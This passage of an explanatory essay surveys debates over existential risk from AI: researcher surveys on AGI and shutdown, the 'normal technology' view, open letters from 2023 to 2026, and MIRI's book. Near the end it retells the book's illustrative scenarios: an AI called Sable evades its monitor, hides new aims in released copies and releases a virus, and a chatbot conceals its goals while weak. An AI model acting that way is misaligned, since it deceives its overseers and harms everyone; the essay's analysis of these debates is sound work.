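6. Paul Christiano on current alignment research
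7. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's careful, premise-by-premise argument came last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for more from people who worked in AI. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to admire the three texts at the bottom of the list, and recommended that machine-learning researchers write more short technical pieces for their peers.

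The ranking only partly supports this advice. Christiano, an AI researcher, came sixth, while Gates, who is not one, came second, perhaps because Gates's talk was about what the readers' own colleagues thought. Everyone read the texts in the same order and could see who had written them. A LessWrong commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* suggested swapping the names, since readers may call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger.

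The more serious objection is that Gates and Burns measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't claim that AI might kill anyone, so they don't explain that claim to readers, even if readers like them. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before. Another thought they might still do some good, because people who start thinking about a topic can reach the harder conclusions on their own. This alarmed a third, who wanted advocates to choose arguments because they are true rather than because people like them.

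### Beliefs, vocabulary and four readings

Severin Field used Gates's interviews to build a questionnaire. He had a language model pull the main objections out of 42 of them, and turned the top nine into statements to agree or disagree with. He then emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, along with around 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his own contacts and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, which paid for the study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the answers of the 111 who responded. Field defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

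The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, slightly shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
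| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
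| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety column rests on very few people. Every average in it is a whole number of sevenths, so it probably describes just seven.

The last statement is the easiest to read too much into. Someone could agree with it while thinking only of terrorists or cyberattacks, and could see concern as part of the job without expecting a disaster. Since 77% agreed with it and 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, at least 20% must have done both.

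Field also asked how well people knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| AI safety term | Unfamiliar | Machine-learning term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | Machine-learning algorithms | 0% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | Logistic regression | 2% |
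| Instrumental convergence | 63% | Markov random fields | 41% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Only 21% of the researchers said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had *heard* of it, which understates their familiarity with it. Coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, is obscure even within the field. About four in ten did not know two of the machine-learning terms either.

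Next, each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. The first was Russell's essay. The second was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

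After the readings, people were slightly more concerned on average, but chance could explain the change. Even the *Wired* article got much the same response as the others, though readers found Russell the most convincing. Field takes their resistance as a sign that they held firm and coherent worldviews.

The survey was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each. Answers to the statement that risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so if you compare two such groups after they have read, the standard error of the difference is

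1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.36 points

One text would have to beat another by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale before anyone could be confident of a difference. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it would still miss a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a weak test of an argument that took Gates an hour to go through.

### Two ways of seeing AI

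Field found that answers tended to cluster into two views, which he calls seeing AI as a **controllable tool** and as an **uncontrollable agent**. People with the first view tended to expect AIs to be tools without goals, to think the risks were overstated, and to believe we can always turn an AI off. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the second view expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

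The distinction is useful and matches what Gates heard. But Field grouped statements rather than people, and he linked statements with correlations as low as 0.25. The average answer to most of the tool statements was close to the middle of the scale, so many respondents probably belonged to neither camp.

Academics and industry staff also scored only about a third of a point below the safety researchers on self-preservation. The groups differed far more on whether we could turn off a misbehaving AI. So the researchers who weren't worried had often accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence, whether or not they knew the term, but were counting on being able to turn the AI off.

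### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

People who knew the safety terms were more worried, and Field infers that some scepticism may come from not having read the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew the term, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 respondents knew it, so the difference amounts to two or three people.

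His best evidence is that only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. But that 15% is about 4 people out of 26. The 26 probably include the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed, given their average. Without them it would be about 4 out of 19, or 21%, which is still below 41%.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that reading about the danger makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and some later join safety fellowships, where they learn the vocabulary. Sceptics who know the literature well may also have been less inclined to fill in another survey about it.

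Gates's interviews offer a partial check, because everyone interviewed heard the argument, whether or not they had met it before. Of the 55 people who accepted the second argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. By a rough count, 53% of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with 64% of those who knew it. These results suggest that many researchers are unworried only because nobody has put the case to them, as Field thinks, but also that a large minority will reject it when they hear it. A cleaner test would measure people's beliefs before and after a full explanation and compare newcomers with the rest, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did with an audience at Harvard.

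Some people know the subject thoroughly and still disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies or had published on related topics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, and the most common worries were that power would concentrate in a few hands and that progress would speed up in secret. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and a safety training programme, so the group probably leaned towards concern.

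O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a London team, surveyed researchers worldwide about their biggest worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they point out that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of a new technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found flawed. Safety advocates who say that sceptical scientists just haven't read enough are giving the same explanation. One survey respondent wrote of not fearing a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet, only what people would do with much stupider AI. Field could fairly reply that this person was rejecting the risk as films portray it.

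### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who know the literature. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that this requires no technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

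Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had to explain that the word didn't mean mundane or predictable. They mainly argue that AI's large effects will take decades, because after someone invents a method, others have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which takes longest. They expect this to leave time to adapt, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

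They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that nobody would let a system make important decisions before it had proved reliable on less important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail early. Like Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o, this is a better answer to the worry about over-literal machines than to MIRI's worry about systems that behave well only while doing so serves their goals.

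Besides doubting the probability, they worry that if AI is normal, drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things worse, because AI's real harms would be the familiar ones, such as inequality. They prefer **resilience**, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents whatever the cause.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about speed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that safety worries will hold back the use of advanced AI for decades. It also objects to labelling a danger "speculative" and then giving it low priority. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post from May 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035, but argues that their predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will.

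Other informed sceptics start from politics and history. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the fear of runaway machines to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's, and call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes the debate. But Good and Wiener had the idea around 1960, and an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true.

By November 2026 the normal-technology position had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and restated their view. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They still think that human and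 organisational change will set the pace, and they treat alignment as one defence among several. They complain that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

Narayanan and Kapoor now disagree with the worried specialists mainly about what would limit a very capable AI, rather than whether AI will become very capable. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts offers little protection if the dangerous system is at work inside the company that built it. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep their most advanced coding and research systems increasingly to themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor did not put a probability on any of this in their original essay, so we can't tell whether they think extinction is less likely than the typical AI researcher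 does.

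## Open letters and the one-sentence statement of 2023

Gates needed about an hour with each researcher. An open letter can reach millions of people but has room for hardly any argument, so it relies on its signatures to show readers whether people who understand the technology share the fear.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the cautious letter of 2015, published a much blunter one. It urged AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, according to Goudarzi (2023). *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes the letter's complaint about "an out-of-control race" among developers. Elon Musk signed, but few people from the leading labs did, and no lab paused training.

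In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs opinion polls, estimated that 51% of US adults would support the pause the letter called for and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities thought its result might be lower because it also told people that other technology leaders disagreed with the letter. But YouGov also presented the opposing view in one of its three versions of the question, and 60% still supported a pause.

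People who share the fear behind a letter may still refuse to sign it because they disagree with its specific request. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone could still believe that six months was too short to achieve anything, or that less careful developers would use the time to catch up. Some experts did accept the danger but reject the remedy, while others thought the letter exaggerated the danger, so a missing signature does not show which view someone held.

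### Twenty-two words

The next letter originated with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. He had worried about extinction since 2012, when he learned about neural networks from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that he had hoped to find experts with good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

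He proposed a short public statement, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The full text was "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 people had signed it by the time it came out.

The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about the exact dangers or how to address them. He said a list of 30 possible remedies would have diluted the message. Each further sentence would also have given somebody a reason not to sign, as the request for a pause had two months earlier.

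In a short introduction above the signatures, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that the statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. For something to be common knowledge, many people must believe it and each must know that the others do.

Suppose six of ten colleagues are worried, and each would say so if she knew of three others. None of them knows of any, so all six keep quiet and everyone in the office assumes nobody else is worried. If four of them sign a public list, the other two will speak up as well, but it is hard to get the first four. The Center showed the statement privately to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it circulated in the labs.

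Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were "only a handful of doomers". In the AI Impacts survey later that year, around four in ten researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, which supports his claim.

By comparing the risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, the signatories showed how large a disaster they had in mind, at a time when most talk of AI's dangers was about jobs and misinformation. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks explained both comparisons. Countries had managed to cooperate to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he wanted the same effort for AI. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid, which showed the value of preparing early.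 Some supporters were glad that the statement left out climate change, because the subject divides Americans by party.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* also points to a change at the White House, where the press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier. A week before the statement, the US government released a new research plan that called for work on existential risk from AI. The statement can't have caused that change, since the plan came first.

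### Who signed, and who did not

Hinton's name came first on the list. He had left Google that month to speak more freely. He had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" after suddenly realising that "these things are getting smarter than us", according to WRAL TechWire. His estimates of the risk since then have ranged from 10% to more than 50%, for differently worded outcomes.

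Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and had taught Krueger in Montreal, was the second signatory. The heads of three leading AI companies followed: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three had met President Biden that month to discuss regulation. Signatories did not have to give a probability.

Altman's view had been public since 2015. Two weeks before the statement, he told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He wanted the government to license the makers of the largest models. In September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

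Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, but he doesn't always describe the danger as extinction. In *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), the Future of Life Institute quotes him saying that Anthropic worries most about "threats to the lives of millions of people". In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is hostile to Anthropic, but the words he quotes are hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of catastrophe and would fit 10% a little better.

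Yann LeCun was the best-known AI researcher not to sign the 2023 statement, though he had signed the milder letter of 2015. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, where nobody else in the leadership signed the statement either. LeCun has since left Meta to found his own company, and he still considers human extinction from AI far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

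Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and had signed the pause letter, but his name was also missing when the statement came out. Perhaps the organisers never asked him. We can infer something from LeCun's absence only because he has explained his views so often.

### What a signature proves

The statement sets a low bar for belief. There are about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts, in expectation, to

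0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths

This is more than any serious estimate of Covid deaths. Someone who was 99% sure that humanity would survive could therefore sincerely call the risk a global priority.

A signature doesn't show that the person was afraid of misaligned AI, either. The statement mentions "extinction from AI" without specifying a cause. When CBS asked Hendrycks how it could happen, one of his examples was people using AI to make biological weapons deadlier than natural diseases (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). A biosecurity expert and a philosopher could both have signed, one worried about terrorists and the other about superintelligence.

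A signature is also stronger evidence of sincerity when the signer risked something by signing. When Krueger entered the field, a young researcher who signed would have been risking a career. By May 2023 Altman had already given his warning to the Senate, and signing committed him to nothing. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak, which is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature.

The list refutes the claim that only people ignorant of AI feared it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world; the two people who wrote the standard AI textbook; and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT. Professors from Chinese universities also signed. But the list should not be read as a survey, because it doesn't show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign.

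### The same sentence, put to the public

Pollsters soon asked ordinary people whether they agreed with the statement. YouGov polled 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, and 70% agreed. The Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, and only about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports both results.

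Rethink Priorities had polled US adults within days of the statement's release and found 59% in agreement and 26% against. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
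| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI will bring benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Of the 31.2% who disagreed with the statement, only 23.4%, or about 7% of everyone asked, volunteered that AI would not cause extinction. Others may have thought so without writing it down. Much of the opposition was to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Many said that climate change, which the statement did not mention, was more urgent.

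Rethink Priorities points out that people can read "alongside" in several ways. It might mean that AI matters exactly as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or just that it should be somewhere on the list. Someone who read it the first way could reject the statement and still want governments to act.

Among people who disagreed, younger ones were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, against 27.8% of older ones). This may help explain the low figure at Harvard, where nearly all respondents would have been young. The students also answered a year later, and nobody seems to have asked for their reasons.

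The people who said "not yet" mostly assumed that nobody needed to worry in 2023 about a danger AI couldn't yet pose. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that we were all still here 39 years later. The complaint about Siri is much less convincing now that AI solves famous open problems in mathematics. The point about the 1984 paper is a version of Landau-Taylor's argument about failed prophecies and has the same weakness.

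Agreeing with a sentence in a poll takes very little effort. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that, despite the publicity the statement received, talking directly about extinction will not build a public movement that could force governments to act. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that a warning about severe harm in general might persuade more people, if they find extinction in particular hard to believe. But a campaign that dropped the word would leave out the danger that Krueger and Hinton feared.

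### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics objected that the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this objection as a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction has effects, such as more hype, more investment and more prominence for technology executives, that distract from present harms.

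The paper gives reasons to doubt both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction. More investment also needn't mean less concern about present harms. The paper does concede to the critics that executives who resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves could well distract from such harms, as could very abstract warnings that openly play down what AI does today.

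The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Then they asked everyone how worried they were about various risks.

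The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and job losses, which suggests that concern about one danger doesn't have to reduce concern about another. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Hoes can hardly have wanted to help the advocates, since she called their concern "sci-fi doom" in a post that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes with irritation.

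The experiments are large, and they answer the simplest form of the objection well. But they measure what people felt just after reading a few headlines, and space on a newspaper's front page or in a minister's diary is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise says the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody has tested the objection as it applies to the few hundred officials and grant-makers some critics worry about.

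The Center for AI Safety tried to answer them by offering common remedies. A week after the statement, it backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, which works mostly on present harms. One would make developers legally liable for the damage their systems do, whether the system had infringed a copyright or helped someone make a chemical weapon. Another would make sure that humans could override an AI's decisions. Both camps can support these proposals, but other measures mainly address the concerns of one camp. A law against biased hiring software does nothing about a superintelligence, and a limit on the size of new models does little about biased hiring.

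### Is it advertising?

Other critics thought the warning served the companies. Popular Science ran the headline *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful. An essay in Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that a company finds it far easier to point at a hypothetical danger than to deal with the harm it is doing now.

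A more practical version of the charge is that large AI companies stood to gain from regulation. Altman was calling for licensing at the time, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a new competitor out of business. This interest was real, and it is a good reason to read the companies' proposals with care.

But marketing doesn't explain the statement. Krueger, the academic who proposed it, had been saying the same thing for a decade when it could only hurt him. Most signatories worked at universities and had no chatbot to sell. Meta didn't join, even though the publicity would have been free. People were also making the argument long before these products existed.

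The critics have a stronger argument when they say that signing required little of the executives. The statement didn't ask them to stop anything, and they went on building AI. A person can believe that a technology may kill everyone and also enjoy the attention this brings, so a warning isn't false just because a company benefits from it. But an executive's signature does add little to the case, and the professors' signatures are better evidence of whether experts are worried.

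### From a priority to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was brief, like the one from May 2023, but demanded much more than the pause letter had. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too.

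The heads of the big American AI companies did not sign the superintelligence statement of October 2025. A month later, the Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) listed six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders and nobody from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. The only chief executive it listed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI.

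Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement that AI might cause extinction, but they did not sign the call for a ban on what they were building. The first committed them to nothing, while the second would have required a great deal of them, so the critics of 2023 would have predicted their choice. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a chief executive might think that a ban would fail or that others would ignore it. In July 2026 Amodei did sign a letter by employees of the AI companies about the pace of development.

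### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company, whose leaders had supported the center in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

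*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The Center said that the company warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages. It also said that Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

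At least six of Anthropic's founders had signed the 2023 statement, as had at least 16 of the people listed on the new statement's website, including Krueger, Hendrycks and Max Tegmark. In three and a half years, people who had publicly agreed that AI might cause extinction had split over whether a company that believed this should be building AI. The new statement also repeats part of the old charge of hype. In 2023 the critics who said that companies profited from talk of danger mostly doubted the danger, but many of those making the charge now are convinced of it.

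Many other signatories are not. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the AI Impacts survey; Steven Pinker; and several winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Hendrycks said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". The statement never mentions extinction, and people could sign it because they feared superintelligence, disliked concentrated power or distrusted the company. It is the least useful of the four as a guide to who believes that AI could kill everyone.

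| Text | What it asked for | Signatories from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | labs to stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | few from the leading labs |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority | heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | a prohibition until it is safe and the public wants it | 15 employees of those three companies, and the head of z.AI |
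| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | people to reject one company's attempt to gain power | co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, among others |

Some who signed against Anthropic have commercial interests of their own. Hugging Face distributes AI models that anyone can download, and Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. If profit is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, it is also a reason to discount their complaints about him. That reason doesn't apply to Soares, who also signed but runs a nonprofit. He says he isn't sure whether it is wrong to build a technology that threatens everyone's life in the belief that you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

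## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and a test of its argument on an audience

The open letters did not explain why AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares made that argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 256-page book published in September 2025. In March 2026, Soares presented the argument at Harvard, where members of the audience estimated the danger before and after hearing him.

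### Why MIRI turned to the public

For most of its history MIRI tried to solve the technical problem itself. It began a large research push in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

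Then ChatGPT appeared, and people outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and for a week the article was the magazine's most visited page. Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

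In its 2024 strategy, MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but had become slightly more hopeful that governments might act. It still thought the new plan "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought the field needed technical evidence aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and the labs more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

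### Why they chose to be blunt

Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for ignoring them:

- Plenty of organisations were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.
- Audiences can tell when someone is managing them.
- MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, and a mild warning could never justify that.

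The last reason is the best of the three, because a legislator who thinks AI is slightly risky will sensibly settle for a slightly stricter law. Soares gives an example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Some of his friends had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged them to write openly about extinction and ask for much more. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

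One friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too mild to make sense. In his view, nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians assumed that the real purpose was to protect big companies from competition. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

He also describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

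Some safety researchers who read *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* disliked Soares's advice to speak as if the danger were obvious. One commented that listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to condescend or fake certainty. He wanted people to state plainly what they believed, and he thought that people who put the risk at 25% and people who put it at 90% could both call the race to superintelligence reckless.

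The book says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that this is not hyperbole. The claim is conditional, which readers of the title can easily miss. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that building it would kill everyone, but they think humanity can still decide not to.

### Gods, a chatbot and a virus

The book has three parts: the argument, a story of how a takeover might happen, and a plan for preventing one. It relies on parables, whereas Carlsmith used numbered premises. In one parable, gods play a game in which each sponsors a family of species. The god of the apes announces that it has nearly won, and the others can't see how, since apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god adds that no ape will ever reach orbit, because an ape's body can't make rocket fuel. The parable is a reply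 to readers who can't imagine how a mind could defeat anyone just by thinking, as was Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with mice twenty years earlier.

The authors spend most effort on the claim that an AI would end up with the wrong goals. They say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it, and they compare training to evolution, as MIRI does elsewhere. They then imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company has trained to keep users engaged, and ask what it would do once it became superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out the four versions:

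1. Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day and say how delighted they are.
2. It turns out to prefer artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to other AIs.
3. Certain strange strings of text set off its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, so it has other AIs send it gibberish for ever.
4. For no reason anyone could have foreseen, it likes its partners angry.

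Only the first version of Mink does what its makers asked, and it does so too literally. By the fourth version, its goal has almost nothing to do with theirs. The sequence should stop readers from concluding, as many did from the paperclip story, that wording an AI's goal carefully is enough. In every version, as long as Mink was too weak to do anything else, it would tell the company that it wanted good conversations with humans.

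In the takeover story, a company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips at once to work on hard mathematics. The company has forbidden Sable to improve itself and uses a smaller AI to monitor it. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that gets around these restrictions, and secretly passes its new aims to the version the company releases to the public. Copies of that version find one another, steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people, including some who are in love with their chatbot.

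Sable doesn't kill everyone at once, because it needs people to keep the electricity on. It releases a virus that feels like a slight cold but gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Governments give AI huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and they let it do the jobs of people who are too sick to work. Once Sable has enough robots, it can kill the remaining humans or build so many factories that their waste heat boils the oceans.

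Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only an illustration and that nobody can know the real route. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far better than any human, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. When MIRI published its 2024 strategy, one commenter called a similar argument of Yudkowsky's a cop-out, because the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant one. Another replied that we can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather two months from now.

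Both comparisons are fair up to a point. But we can predict that Stockfish will win from its record against people, and we can predict the climate because we understand the physics, whereas we have no record of contests with superintelligences. Being unable to say how an AI would defeat us doesn't count against the book's conclusion, but that conclusion still depends on the earlier argument that an AI would be both hostile in effect and far stronger than us.

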